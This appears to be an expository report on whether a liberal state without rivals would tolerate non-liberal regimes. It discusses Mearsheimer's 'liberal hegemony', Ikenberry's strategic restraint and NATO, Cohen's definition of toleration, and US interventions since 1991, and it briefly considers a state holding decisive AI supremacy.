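# Would an unrivalled liberal power tolerate other regimes? Regime change after 1991 and the prospect of AI supremacy

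## What the dispute is about: power, liberal government and toleration between states

Political scientists and philosophers disagree about whether a liberal state leaves non-liberal countries alone once it grows so strong that no other state can stop it. They have argued about this since 1991, when the Soviet Union ended and the United States no longer had a rival close to its own strength. The argument draws on theories of why states act as they do, moral philosophy and some thirty-five years of American foreign policy, and much of it also depends on what the terms mean.

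A liberal state rests on individual rights, elected government and the rule of law. In this sense, Britain under the right-wing Margaret Thatcher was as liberal as Sweden under the left-wing Olof Palme. Such a state tolerates a great deal at home. The philosopher Jean Hampton called toleration "the substantive heart of liberalism", a phrase with which Andrew Jason Cohen begins his analysis in *Defining Toleration*. But liberals also hold that individual rights belong to everybody, including people who live under dictators. A liberal government therefore has liberal reasons both to leave a foreign dictatorship alone and to act against it. The dispute is over which reason prevails when no outside power can punish the choice.

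### Power without a rival

A great power is a state strong enough to put up a serious fight against the strongest state in the world. Political scientists count the great powers to describe the world's "polarity". A multipolar world has three or more, a bipolar world has two, and a unipolar world has one, called the unipole. Polarity matters a great deal to realists, who explain what states do mainly by power and the search for security. They argue that because no world government protects states from one another, a great power with rivals has to put its survival first and can act on its ideals only where that is safe, while a unipole has more freedom to act on them.

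Two realists, Christopher Layne and John Mearsheimer, disagree about when the United States first became unrivalled. *Roundtable XI-2* (Jervis, Layne and colleagues, 2019) contains four reviews of Mearsheimer's 2018 book *The Great Delusion*, together with his reply. Layne dates the first "unipolar moment" to 1945, when American factories turned out more than half of the world's production, the United States held about half of the world's monetary reserves, and no other country had the atomic bomb. Mearsheimer replies that military strength matters a great deal in measuring power, and that the Soviet Union came out of the war with by far the most powerful army in the world. He considers the Cold War bipolar and dates unipolarity from its end.

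Usual practice follows Mearsheimer, who calls the American case the only unipolarity in recorded history, so any general claim about how unipoles behave rests on a single example. The end date of American unipolarity is also uncertain. Jack Snyder, another of the reviewers, thought in 2019 that the unipolar moment had already passed, with China and to some degree Russia as rivals again.

### The rule against intervention

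Regime change is the removal or replacement of a country's government or political system by an outside power. It conflicts with self-determination, a people's claim to settle its own political system and status without outside control. Article 1(2) of the United Nations Charter lists respect for self-determination among the organisation's purposes, and Article 1(3) adds the encouragement of human rights and fundamental freedoms for all. These two purposes can conflict where a dictator rules, since the people there may never have chosen their political system or status. Defenders of intervention can then appeal to self-determination as readily as opponents can.

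Arguments about intervention rely mostly on two provisions of the UN Charter. Article 2(4) prohibits member states from threatening or using force against another state's territory or political independence. Article 2(7) prohibits the UN itself from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except through enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which covers threats to peace and acts of aggression. Read literally, neither article stops one government from paying for another country's opposition newspapers, because Article 2(4) covers only force and Article 2(7) binds only the UN.

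The broader rule of non-intervention, that states must not coerce one another over their internal affairs, comes mainly from customary law. In 1986 the International Court of Justice applied it to American support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, and held that these affairs include a state's choice of political system.

The Security Council can order sanctions (Article 41) and, if those fall short, military action (Article 42), but any of its five permanent members, including the United States, can veto these measures. The Charter therefore sets a legal standard for judging the strongest state but provides no means of enforcing it against that state.

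### What counts as toleration

In Cohen's definition, an agent tolerates something when she opposes it, believes she can interfere, and intentionally refrains on principle. Applied to states, this means that a state tolerates another regime when it objects to that regime, could interfere, and holds back for a reason other than inability or the losses it would suffer.

Objection is the easiest condition of toleration to overlook. Cohen remarks that the United States could interfere with Iceland if it decided to, and could also tolerate it. But Iceland is a democracy, so Washington has little to object to in its form of government, and leaving Iceland alone does not show how Washington treats regimes it dislikes. A dictatorship that the United States arms and finances is not a good example of toleration either, since, as Cohen writes, "one does not tolerate what one promotes". The cases that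 matter are unfriendly or repressive governments that a strong liberal state could realistically weaken or remove.

Cohen illustrates the role of the reason with a parent who discovers that a child smokes. Letting it go so that the child can grow into an independent adult is toleration, but letting it go because nothing would work, or because it isn't worth the effort, is resignation. Cohen (2013), in *Toleration*, rules out laziness and fear on the same ground. This is a little harder to apply to states, which have no minds to inspect. Cohen's answer is that toleration by a state is a matter of policy, so an observer has to judge it by laws, stated doctrines and the choices a government makes when it could easily interfere.

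Some philosophers count restraint as toleration even when its motive is to avoid the burden of interfering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration* describes a "permission" form, in which a ruler lets a minority live by its beliefs on the ruler's terms, perhaps only because every alternative would be more burdensome. It gives as an example the Edict of Nantes of 1598, which granted French Protestants limited rights. By that looser standard, a unipole that holds back to save money does tolerate its neighbours. The stricter standard better suits the question of what happens once interference takes little money or effort. Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes in 1685, long after the Protestants had lost the fortified towns that once made them hard to attack.

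The distinction between principled and practical reasons for not intervening is also not entirely sharp. Cohen (2021), in *What Liberals Should Tolerate Internationally*, points out that soldiers are persons with moral worth, so a government that refuses to risk their lives has a moral reason for refusing. He treats the moral presumption against violating another state's sovereignty as a separate matter. Greater power can weaken the first reason by reducing the risk to soldiers, but it does not weaken the second. In Cohen's view, China's invasion of Tibet made outside intervention permissible in principle, though the danger may have been so great that the United States in particular ought not to have tried it. A state that could have intervened at little risk would not have had that excuse.

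### Why a balance of power hides the answer

Groups of roughly equal strength often leave one another alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the Peace of Augsburg of 1555, a settlement between Catholics and Lutherans in the Holy Roman Empire, and adds that under such a compromise the stronger side may no longer see a reason for toleration once the balance shifts. Great powers in a bipolar world are in a similar position. In 1956 Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary, and the United States, which detested the Hungarian regime, did not send troops. It would have stayed out whether it respected other countries' independence on principle or merely feared nuclear war, so an observer cannot infer its motive from the episode.

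The United States was not necessarily intolerant. On the encyclopedia's account, a party without the power to interfere can still be tolerant if it would not use that power once it had it, but nobody can check whether it would. Rivalry also makes interventions hard to interpret, because a great power may overthrow a foreign government simply to keep it out of the enemy camp, whatever it thinks of how that government treats its citizens.

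Both explanations weaken without a rival. The unipole no longer has to hold back or meddle for fear of another great power, so its behaviour is better evidence of its own inclinations.

Even an unrivalled power has practical reasons not to interfere, since occupied peoples resist, armies cost money, and some non-liberal states have nuclear weapons. Mearsheimer (2019), in *Realism and Restraint*, hopes that a liberal unipole will give up trying to remake the world after enough failures, and will come to respect nationalism, the belief that a nation should have its own state and be ruled by its own members. A unipole that stopped for this reason would be acting sensibly, but by the strict definition it would have resigned itself to other regimes rather than tolerated them, and it might start again if its chances of success improved.

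### Six ways to change another country

A state that wants another country to govern itself differently can use means ranging from very mild to violent. Democracy promotion, meaning any outside effort to make a country democratic, can use all of them.

| Means, from mild to coercive | What the outside state does | A case |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Governs itself in a way that others may want to copy | Western Europe in the eyes of East European reformers in 1989 |
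| Membership conditions | Offers entry to a club only to countries that meet its political terms | The European Union's requirement, since 1993, that applicants have stable democratic institutions |
| Aid to opposition groups | Pays, trains or advises parties, media and protest movements | American funding for opponents of Slobodan Milošević in Serbia in 2000 |
| Sanctions | Cuts off trade, finance or travel to press a government to change | American sanctions on apartheid South Africa from 1986 |
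| Covert action | Works in secret to weaken or overthrow a government | The 1953 coup in Iran, with American and British backing |
| Invasion | Sends an army to remove the government | Iraq in 2003 |

Where toleration stops on this ladder depends on what counts as interference. For Cohen, a person who makes another's action more difficult is no longer tolerating it, but rational persuasion is not interference. A liberal state can therefore set an example and argue loudly for democracy while tolerating every dictatorship. Sanctions, covert action and invasion are clearly interference, and funding a government's domestic opponents probably is too.

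Membership conditions are the hard case. In principle, a country can decline an offer and be no worse off than before, but a small country whose trade depends almost entirely on the neighbouring bloc may feel it has little choice.

In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice found that the United States broke the customary rule of non-intervention by training and arming the Contras, but not by cutting aid and imposing a trade embargo. A state can therefore obey that rule and still fail Cohen's test of toleration.

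The two sides often have different rungs in mind. Layne, in the roundtable by Jervis and colleagues, writes of liberal states embarking on wars of regime change. In his reply, Mearsheimer cites three American policies as evidence that liberal ideas guided American policy after the Cold War. The first is the Bush Doctrine, a plan to spread democracy across the greater Middle East, which he links directly to the invasion of Iraq. The second is "engagement" with China, mostly through trade and membership of international institutions. The third is the eastward expansion of the European Union and of NATO, the American-led military alliance, combined with support for the "colour revolutions", the mass protests that toppled or blocked governments in countries such as Georgia and Ukraine.

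Mearsheimer argues that these policies share a motive, and they may well do so, but they differ in how coercive they are. Someone who accepts that the motive is shared can still deny that admitting Poland to an alliance it had asked to join shows any intolerance of other regimes. The claim that liberal states cannot leave others alone may be true of speeches and subsidies but false of armies, so it means little until someone specifies the degree of coercion.

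### From 1991 to the present

The Soviet Union ended in December 1991. American troops landed in Haiti in 1994, after its military rulers had agreed to make way for the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide. NATO bombed Bosnian Serb forces in 1995. In 1999 it bombed Yugoslavia and admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. The United States and its allies drove the Taliban from power in Afghanistan in late 2001 and overthrew Saddam Hussein in Iraq in 2003. Protesters forced out Georgia's president in 2003 and overturned a presidential election result in Ukraine in 2004. Also in 2004, seven more countries joined NATO and ten joined the European Union. In 2011 a NATO air campaign helped Libyan rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. In August 2021 the Taliban retook Kabul and the last American forces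 left Afghanistan. Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face criminal charges.

### The positions

Mearsheimer holds that liberalism itself drives a state to crusade once no rival holds it back. Defenders of the post-1991 order (the institutions, alliances and practices that the United States has led since the Soviet Union ended) hold that a liberal leader restrains its own power by accepting rules that bind it too. The political scientist G. John Ikenberry is the best known of them. John Rawls and other liberal philosophers hold that liberal principles themselves require a liberal state to leave some non-liberal societies alone, even if it could change them. William Wohlforth, a realist who reviewed Mearsheimer's book, holds that any dominant power would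 have acted much as the United States did, whatever its ideology.

The argument has lasted partly because these claims are of different kinds. Mearsheimer and Wohlforth could agree on the facts of every American intervention and still disagree about the cause. Ikenberry's view can be checked directly against the historical record, and it is weakened if the rules did not restrain the United States when it badly wanted to act. Rawls's claim is about what a liberal state ought to do, so a government that ignores it does not refute it.

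AI supremacy, as this report uses the term, is a lead in artificial intelligence so large that no other state or coalition could resist its holder. It would put one state in the position of the United States after 1991, and perhaps in a stronger one. If the holder were liberal and the same technology also made interference easier, much of the restraint that now comes from the difficulty of interfering would disappear. Any remaining restraint would have to come from principle or from rules the holder had chosen to obey.

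## Mearsheimer's argument that an unchecked liberal state will crusade

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, thinks that an unrivalled liberal state will crusade because it takes its own principles seriously. *The Great Delusion* (Mearsheimer, 2018) presents this as a general theory of how liberal great powers behave. *Bound to Fail* (Mearsheimer, 2019) applies it to the international institutions that the United States led after the Cold War.

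He calls such a state's strategy "liberal hegemony". In *Get Real*, a sympathetic review of the book, the philosopher John Gray quotes his definition, under which the state tries to turn as many countries as possible into liberal democracies while also promoting an open world economy and building international institutions. Mearsheimer treats the spread of liberal democracy as the most important of these aims. A slide for his lecture at the London School of Economics (Mearsheimer 2019) marks it with three asterisks and the other two aims with one each.

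### From universal rights to regime change

Mearsheimer's argument begins with individual rights. Liberals in the tradition of John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, hold that people have rights before they have a government. Since no government grants these rights, people in every country have them equally. The lecture slides put this as an equation, "Individualism + Inalienable Rights = Universalism", and call it the taproot of liberal hegemony. Few liberals would reject this logic.

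If everyone has rights, a liberal state has reason to care when a foreign government violates them, which happens somewhere all the time. Mearsheimer thinks a powerful liberal state will monitor other countries' human rights records, feel compelled to intervene, and conclude that the lasting remedy is for as many people as possible to live in liberal democracies. This reasoning, he writes, "leads straight to an active policy of regime change".

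Belief in universal rights does not by itself justify regime change. Someone can believe that Burmese farmers have a right to free speech and also that no foreign army may enforce it. To support an invasion, they must also believe that outsiders may enforce the right, that force will work, and that the harm done along the way is acceptable. Mearsheimer often hedges the step from rights to invasion, writing that a liberal state is "apt to conclude" that regime change is the answer. His argument is best understood as a psychological claim that people who believe in universal rights and command a very strong army find it hard to stand by.

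Mearsheimer argues that liberals' tolerance does not extend to illiberal states. Most liberals value tolerance because they think people will never agree on what makes a good life, so each person should be free to decide. But he says they do claim to know that a good life requires a state that protects individual rights. They can therefore accept religious differences but not illiberal states, which in their view never give rights the protection they deserve.

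This answer is strong for a regime that jails its critics but weaker for a nonliberal society that is peaceful, respects basic human rights and consults its members. Mearsheimer does not distinguish the two, and much of the liberal philosophers' reply depends on that distinction.

Mearsheimer also argues that tolerance is harder between states because no authority stands above them. Within a country, some people cannot bear disagreement, so liberalism needs a state above society that writes the rules, settles disputes and stops citizens from killing one another over their beliefs. A unipole can do some of this work among states, but it is also a party to many of the disputes, and nobody polices it.

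### Safety, and the chance to act

Concern for foreigners' rights might not be enough to make a liberal state send soldiers abroad. Mearsheimer adds that liberals also have a security motive, because they believe democracies do not fight one another. The usual explanation, which goes back to Immanuel Kant, is that citizens who will bear the burdens of a war are slow to vote for one. If that is right, every new democracy makes the existing ones safer.

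American presidents of both parties have endorsed the idea. Desch (2008) notes in *America's Liberal Illiberalism* that Bill Clinton's 1996 National Security Strategy tied American safety to the spread of democracy, and that George W. Bush told Congress in 2004, "Our aim is a democratic peace." Mearsheimer does not think liberalism promotes peace among states. His argument requires only that liberal leaders believe it does, so disproving the democratic peace would not weaken his account of their motives.

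The belief matters because governments usually have to weigh the moral case for toppling a dictator against the danger, and a leader who thinks that doing so also improves national security has much less reason to hesitate. The lecture slides list another supposed benefit, that a world of liberal democracies is safe for liberal democracy itself. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan expressed the same concern for democracy's survival in a 1974 lecture that Desch quotes, arguing that democracy in one country "would not last".

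Mearsheimer argues that these motives lead to a crusade only under unipolarity, when no rival can take advantage of a state that is busy elsewhere. This premise concerns the distribution of power and would apply to any state in the same position.

Mearsheimer concludes from these premises that a liberal unipole will almost always pursue liberal hegemony. He writes that a "crusader impulse" is wired into liberal democracies, especially their elites, and that liberal regimes have "little agency" once the chance arises.

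"Almost always" is a lot to claim from one unipole. The claim is also less general than it looks, because the lecture gives three causes of the American strategy: unipolarity, the liberalism of the United States, and an American nationalism that added what Mearsheimer calls an unhealthy dose of hubris. He cites Madeleine Albright, Clinton's secretary of state, who called the United States the "indispensable nation". If the hubris was necessary, a more modest liberal unipole might have acted differently. David Hendrickson, in *John Mearsheimer and the Future of the Damaged Liberal Dream*, agrees with much of the attack on recent American interventions but objects that Mearsheimer writes about what "liberal great powers" do and will do when he should be writing about the record of the United States.

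### Two kinds of liberalism

Mearsheimer thinks some liberals are more inclined than others to remake other societies. He distinguishes modus vivendi liberals, who mainly want the state to keep the peace and leave people alone, from progressive liberals, who also want it to promote equal opportunity and are confident that it can. Modus vivendi liberals see rights mostly as freedoms from interference, such as freedom of speech and the right to own property, while progressive liberals add rights to things a government must provide.

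A review of the book in The American Conservative traces progressive liberalism in the United States from Alexander Hamilton and Henry Clay through Franklin Roosevelt and Lyndon Johnson, and modus vivendi liberalism from Thomas Jefferson and Andrew Jackson through Ronald Reagan.

Mearsheimer thinks progressives have won so completely that both American parties govern as progressives, whatever Republicans say in speeches. His evidence includes a law Reagan signed in 1986 that forbids hospitals to turn away people who come to an emergency room for treatment, whether or not they are citizens. Mearsheimer reads it as declaring health care a human right. He also cites federal spending, which grew by 8.7 percent a year under Reagan between 1982 and 1985 but by 1.4 percent a year under Barack Obama between 2010 and 2013.

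The spending comparison is weak evidence. The Obama years began just after the emergency spending of the financial crisis, so growth started from a high base. Much of the increase under Reagan paid for weapons. The hospital law is a better example because it shows that a president who distrusted government still expanded what government guarantees.

Mearsheimer attributes the victory more to the demands of modern life than to the quality of the arguments. He names three forces behind it, beginning with the Industrial Revolution, which created large companies, trade unions and universities that affected millions of people. To avoid depressions and unrest in such a society, a state has to manage the economy, schooling and labour relations. Even a government that dislikes social engineering (deliberate attempts to redesign how a society works) ends up doing a good deal of it.

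Progressive liberalism explains why a liberal state thinks it can change other countries, while universal rights explain only why it would want to. A government that has spent decades running large programmes to reshape its own society will more readily believe that it can build a functioning democracy in another country.

Bunk's *Warfare State*, an excerpted essay on Mearsheimer's work, says he argues that progressive liberalism replaced a laissez-faire liberalism that had guided American foreign policy in the nineteenth century and did not presume to know what was best for other people. The dates fit only loosely, because American troops occupied Haiti in 1915 and the Dominican Republic in 1916, well before the New Deal created the modern American welfare state. Either progressive confidence had already taken hold in Washington, or a state can try to reform its neighbours without much of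 it.

### Realist, agnostic and ideological orders

In *Bound to Fail*, Mearsheimer turns from single states to international orders, which he defines as organised groups of international institutions that help govern how their members deal with one another. An order's type depends on how many great powers there are and, if there is only one, on that state's ideology.

| Type of order | Number of great powers | Belief of the leading state | Treatment of other regimes |
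|---|---|---|---|
| Realist | Two or more | Makes little difference | Great powers use institutions to compete, and work with useful regimes of any kind |
| Agnostic | One | Does not claim that its system suits everyone | The unipole manages its relations with other states without trying to convert them |
| Ideological | One | Claims that its system suits everyone | The unipole tries to spread its own system |

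The Cold War is the standard example of realist orders. The United States and the Soviet Union each led a group of allies whose institutions served the rivalry, and the American group did not require its members to be democracies. Portugal was a founding member of NATO in 1949, when António Salazar ruled it as a dictator. An ideological order became possible only when the Soviet Union ended. No agnostic order has existed in modern times, because the only unipole so far has been liberal.

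Mearsheimer calls both liberalism and communism "universalistic", meaning that they claim to suit everyone. The Soviet Union worked to spread communism worldwide through bodies such as the Comintern, the Moscow-run association of communist parties. His theory implies that if the Soviet Union had outlasted the United States and become the only great power, it would have built an ideological order of its own. Any state, liberal or not, that thinks its political system is right for all of humanity will therefore try to export it once nobody can stop it.

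This typology has no place for toleration in the strict sense, which would require a unipole that believes its system is right for everyone but thinks it wrong to impose it. In a realist order, a great power has rivals that give it reason to hold back, and it cares little about other regimes' ideology. The leader of an agnostic order does not object to how other states govern themselves, so it has nothing to tolerate, while the leader of an ideological order objects strongly and tries to change them. Mearsheimer would say that a tolerant unipole is unlikely to exist for long. Liberal philosophers such as John Rawls describe a state of this kind and argue that liberal principles require such restraint.

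### Why he expects the crusade to fail

Mearsheimer thinks that liberal hegemony fails because it collides with two stronger forces, nationalism and the balance of power.

Mearsheimer bases his case for nationalism on the view that people are social beings who are born into groups and shaped by them, whereas liberals begin with individuals. He thinks people are more loyal to their nation than to any other group except their family. Nations want to run their own affairs and resent foreigners who try to do it for them, even foreigners who share their ideology. Communist governments in Eastern Europe and China, for example, disliked taking orders from Moscow. He adds that reformers from outside rarely understand the country they are reforming and often cannot speak its language, and that support for individual rights is shallow in most of the world. In his lecture, he notes that liberal democracies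 have never made up half of the world's states.

In Eastern Europe, however, nationalism also helped liberal government to spread. Poles and Czechs resented Soviet control, and once they were rid of it they built liberal democracies and asked to join NATO. Nationalism seems to work against foreign control, and against liberalism mainly when the foreigners in control are liberals.

The balance of power is the other obstacle. States that feel threatened arm themselves, find allies or fight. Russian leaders have objected to NATO's eastward expansion since the mid-1990s, and Mearsheimer thinks liberals ignored these objections because they regarded balance-of-power thinking as out of date.

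This part of his explanation is harder to reconcile with unipolarity. Balancing can make it harder for a unipole to act in particular places, but cannot stop it until some other state grows much stronger. If a unipole kept its lead, nationalism would be the main obstacle left.

America's lead did erode, and Mearsheimer argues in *Bound to Fail* that the liberal order helped to cause this. Open trade made China richer and therefore stronger. In liberal countries, lost jobs, open borders and the transfer of decisions to international bodies produced a nationalist backlash. His lecture gives the arrival of Donald Trump as one reason why liberal hegemony was ending, and the rise of China together with the recovery of Russian power as the other. He predicted a thin realist order to manage the world economy, alongside two rival groups of states led by Washington and Beijing. *The Iron Cage of International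 Anarchy* (Mearsheimer 2026) treats competition between great powers as a permanent feature of the modern world.

Mearsheimer recommends a foreign policy of restraint, but he would still have the United States fight, if necessary, in its own hemisphere, Europe, East Asia and the Persian Gulf. He also wants it to remain the most powerful state in the world and to stop any other state from dominating its own region. A weak country in one of those places would gain some protection under his policy, since the United States would no longer care how it is governed, but it would still be in trouble if it helped a rival.

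Mearsheimer supports liberalism at home and calls liberal democracy the best political order "by a long shot". His hope that a unipole will give up the crusade after enough failures makes his theory harder to test. The theory can attribute continued intervention by a liberal unipole to the crusading impulse, and an end to intervention to lessons learned from failure. Only a liberal unipole that left unfriendly regimes alone from the start would be strong evidence against it.

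### Hartz, Desch and the fear of what is not liberal

Michael Desch, another American political scientist, had reached a similar conclusion a decade earlier by a different argument. He asked why a country with a long liberal tradition had taken up policies that seemed to violate it, including the pursuit of global dominance, a preventive war in Iraq, limits on civil liberties and the torture of prisoners. He argued that such policies, or arguments for them, had support in both parties and appeared before the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, which were the usual explanation. Congress, for example, made the removal of Saddam Hussein official American policy in 1998, by 360 votes to 38 in the House and without objection in the Senate.

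His own answer builds on *The Liberal Tradition in America* (1955) by the political theorist Louis Hartz. European liberals had to fight kings, aristocrats and later socialists, so they grew used to living alongside people with different ideas. The United States never had a feudal past to overthrow, and Hartz thought Americans therefore came to see liberal principles as self-evident and anyone who rejected them as wicked or incomprehensible. He called this "Lockean absolutism". At home it produced the panics over communism after both world wars. Abroad, he thought, it led Americans either to withdraw from alien things or to transform them, because American liberalism "cannot live in comfort constantly by their side".

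Here Hartz directly denies that a liberal country of this kind can tolerate others. He also thinks such a country intervenes partly out of fear, whereas Mearsheimer attributes intervention to confidence and concern for other people's rights.

Desch describes the American outlook using four assumptions that the political scientist Robert Packenham found in American development policy: that economic and political development is easy, that all good things go together, that radicalism and revolution are bad, and that democracy matters more than order. Packenham thought the first two made Americans too optimistic, the third made them hostile to revolutions, and the fourth made them arrogant. Desch finds all four in the Bush administration's statements about Iraq.

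The assumptions on this list can explain opposing policies. Dislike of revolution explains why a government would back a coup against a left-wing movement, and a preference for democracy over order explains why it would overthrow a friendly dictator. Desch sees the tension and suggests that liberals accept disorder now for the sake of lasting peace later. But assumptions that fit both policies are of little help in predicting which one a government will choose.

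Desch's account of power is more useful. The liberal tradition is constant, so it cannot by itself explain why American policy changes. He argues that policy changes with how free the United States is to act. His best example is Woodrow Wilson, president from 1913 to 1921. Wilson worked mainly through agreements and international organisations in Europe, where the United States was not dominant. In Latin America and the Caribbean, where it was, he used the military at least seven times to change governments, in Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Haiti and Mexico. Since Wilson held the same beliefs in both places, the difference is easier to attribute to power. The comparison is not conclusive, because he may also have respected Europeans more than he did Haitians.

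Jonathan Monten, another scholar of American foreign policy, had offered a less pessimistic account. He distinguished two traditions in American liberalism, one of spreading democracy by example and one of spreading it actively, and argued that both power and changes in liberal ideas determined which prevailed. If so, a powerful liberal state could in principle be persuaded to limit itself to setting an example.

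Desch answers that ideas have not made that difference. He can think of no powerful liberal state that passed up dominance, while some non-liberal great powers, from ancient Sparta to Bismarck's Germany, often did. The comparison is weak because it includes only two powerful liberal states, Britain and the United States, and because Bismarck's Germany had strong neighbours to worry about. Sparta is also an awkward example, because after defeating Athens in 404 BC it backed a small group of oligarchs, later known as the Thirty Tyrants, in place of the democracy.

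Desch also cites Melvin Small and J. David Singer's calculation that liberal states waged 65 percent of the wars between 1871 and 1965 that did not involve major powers on both sides. He takes this as a sign that liberal states direct their zeal at the weak. But Britain and France held the two largest overseas empires for most of that period, and they would probably have fought many small wars to win and keep them even without any wish to spread liberalism.

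Desch's claim about domestic policy is the most original part of his article. He argues that liberals came to accept torture partly because they regarded terrorists as people outside civilisation, who had forfeited its protections. John Yoo, a lawyer in Bush's Justice Department, compared terrorists to pirates and slave traders, and some prominent liberals reasoned in much the same way. But dictatorships that reject liberalism also torture, and liberal organisations such as the American Civil Liberties Union protested loudly at the time. Desch has probably identified how some liberals excused torture to themselves, but he has not shown that liberalism caused it.

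He adds that conservative military officers were the most consistent defenders of the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect prisoners of war, largely because the rules also protect American soldiers. Desch is happy to rely on such practical restraint. His remedy is "Liberalism in one country", with Locke's principles at home and Machiavelli's abroad. This is close to Mearsheimer's remedy, but it faces an additional difficulty because, if Hartz was right that liberal absolutism also breeds intolerance inside the United States, keeping liberalism at home does not cure that intolerance.

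### Which premise each critic denies

Mearsheimer's critics accept different parts of his argument, and few of them reject all of it.

| Premise | Kind of claim | Who disputes it |
|---|---|---|
| Rights belong to everyone | Logical | Few liberals |
| A liberal state will therefore want to replace governments that violate them | Psychological, though he often presents it as logical | Rawls, who argues that liberal principles require leaving some non-liberal societies alone |
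| Liberal leaders believe that more democracies mean more peace | Psychological | Few people, though many doubt that the belief is true |
| Only a unipole is free to act on these motives | Structural | Layne |
| A liberal unipole will almost always act on them | Psychological, inferred from one case | Wohlforth, Pitts and Hendrickson |
| Nationalism will defeat it | Psychological | Snyder, in part |

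Rawls and Mearsheimer disagree more about whether liberal states' intolerance comes from liberalism or from a misunderstanding of it, and less about what those states will do.

The table omits Ikenberry's objection because he can accept that liberal states want to spread their system and still deny that offering membership in shared institutions is a crusade.

Reviewers in the roundtable by Jervis and colleagues raise the other objections. William Wohlforth thinks Mearsheimer has not shown that liberalism is the cause, because he does not examine how illiberal states behave or the occasions when the United States held back. Jack Snyder thinks liberal policies, properly applied, can ease the economic strains that feed hostile nationalism.

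Christopher Layne and Jennifer Pitts criticise Mearsheimer's theory from opposite sides. Layne argues that the United States has pursued liberal hegemony for over a century, whether or not it had rivals. If he is right, Mearsheimer's prediction about an unrivalled liberal power survives and may even be too mild, because rivals restrain such a state less than Mearsheimer supposes. Pitts argues that Mearsheimer exaggerates how far Washington has tried to establish democracies, since it has backed illiberal regimes when they served its interests, including those of American business. If she is right, the prediction is in doubt, and an unrivalled liberal power may tolerate dictators who are useful to it.

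## The case for the liberal order built after the Cold War

G. John Ikenberry can agree with Mearsheimer that liberal governments would like other countries to become liberal democracies, but he denies that a strong liberal state has to crusade for this. With Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, he has argued since the 1990s that the United States achieved many of its aims after 1945 by building institutions that other countries wanted to join. They wanted to join partly because the United States accepted limits on its own power. Political scientists call this view liberal internationalism.

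Most of the institutions date from the 1940s and 1950s, when they mainly served North America, Western Europe and Japan. After 1991 the United States and its partners extended them to former communist countries and much of the rest of the world.

### Why the strongest state would accept limits

In *After Victory* (2001), Ikenberry compares what the leading states did after the wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945, and after the Cold War. The winner can dominate weaker states, abandon them, or try to use its temporary lead to build an order they accept. Ikenberry recommends the last course. But weaker states have little reason to trust the winner, which could still dominate or abandon them later.

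His solution is "strategic restraint", in which the leading state agrees to rules and joint procedures that limit its ability to act alone, and gives weaker states a voice in decisions. Because those states can see decisions coming and argue against them, they have less to fear from the leader, so they stop looking for allies against it and consent to its leadership. Over time their armies, companies and ministries come to depend on the shared institutions, and leaving becomes harder for everyone, including the leader. By the time the leader has passed its peak, the other members have their own reasons to keep the order going.

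Roland (2003), in a review of the book, quotes Ikenberry's summary that stable orders have "low returns to power and high returns to institutions". Similarly, a constitution prevents a party that wins an election from abolishing the other parties, so the losers can accept the result.

Ikenberry argues that the strongest state has a selfish reason to accept all this, because rules written while it is strong can protect its interests after it weakens. According to *Soft Sells*, a critical review of his *Liberal Leviathan* (2011) in The Nation, he repeatedly points out that no hegemon (a state that leads an order of other states) can stay on top for ever.

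This is a good reason for restraint, but it is not toleration in Cohen's strict sense, because the leader holds back to gain something. The reason also depends on the leader expecting to decline. A state that believed its lead was permanent would have much less to gain from binding itself, though it might still prefer willing partners to resentful ones.

### How NATO binds its members

NATO is the main example in Deudney and Ikenberry (1999), *The nature and sources of liberal international order*. They call NATO's method "co-binding", in which states lock one another into institutions that limit them all. The allies of 1949 feared the Soviet Union, but many also feared Germany and worried that the Americans would leave Europe, as they had after the First World War. Lord Ismay, NATO's first secretary general, described its purpose as keeping the Russians out, the Germans down and the Americans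 in.

The United States promised to treat an attack on any NATO member as an attack on all. The allies then went further than traditional alliances did, planning their forces jointly and setting up international commands. When West Germany joined in 1955, its rebuilding of an army alarmed France less than it otherwise would have, because German troops served under allied command. Members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a NATO operation.

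Allies can also influence the United States from the inside. The president shares power with Congress and dozens of agencies, so a foreign government has many people to lobby and usually some warning of policy changes. Deudney and Ikenberry call this "penetrated hegemony". They suggest that a dominant Japan would have met more resistance, because outsiders find it harder to influence Japanese policy.

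In 1966 President Charles de Gaulle withdrew French forces from NATO's joint command and told the Americans to remove their troops from France. They left within about a year, and France remained a member of the alliance. In 1968 the Soviet Union sent tanks into Czechoslovakia, its ally, to stop the government's reforms. The contrast supports the claim that the American-led alliance rested more on consent than the Soviet one did.

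NATO also survived the Soviet collapse, although realists who explained the alliance by the Soviet threat had expected it to weaken. Ikenberry (1998), in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, argued that they had underrated binding institutions and American restraint. Mearsheimer can reply that NATO survived because an unrivalled United States wanted to use it to spread liberal democracy. NATO's survival therefore counts against the simple balance-of-power prediction but does not show which of the two explanations is right.

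NATO's rules limit what the alliance does but leave each member free to act outside it. When France and Germany opposed the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States went ahead with other partners. Yugoslavia had no say in NATO's 1999 decision to bomb it, although every ally did. A leading state uses strategic restraint to reassure states whose cooperation it wants. The regimes a liberal power is most likely to attack are usually outside these institutions, and it has no similar need for their consent.

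### The countries that asked to join

Deudney and Ikenberry borrow the phrase "empire by invitation" from the historian Geir Lundestad, who used it for American influence in Western Europe after 1945. The former communist countries invited American influence in a similar way in the 1990s. NATO had sixteen members when the Soviet Union ended and has thirty-two now, and most of the new members were once under communist rule. In Hungary's 1997 referendum, about 85 percent of those who voted supported joining NATO. Finland and Sweden, which had stayed out of the alliance throughout the Cold War, joined in 2023 and 2024 after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

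This demand is awkward for Mearsheimer, who treats the enlargement of NATO and the European Union as a leading example of liberal hegemony. Washington may well have wanted to remake Eastern Europe, but Poland's leaders wanted much the same and had begun to do it themselves. Enlargement needed both the offer and the demand, so American motives alone can't explain it.

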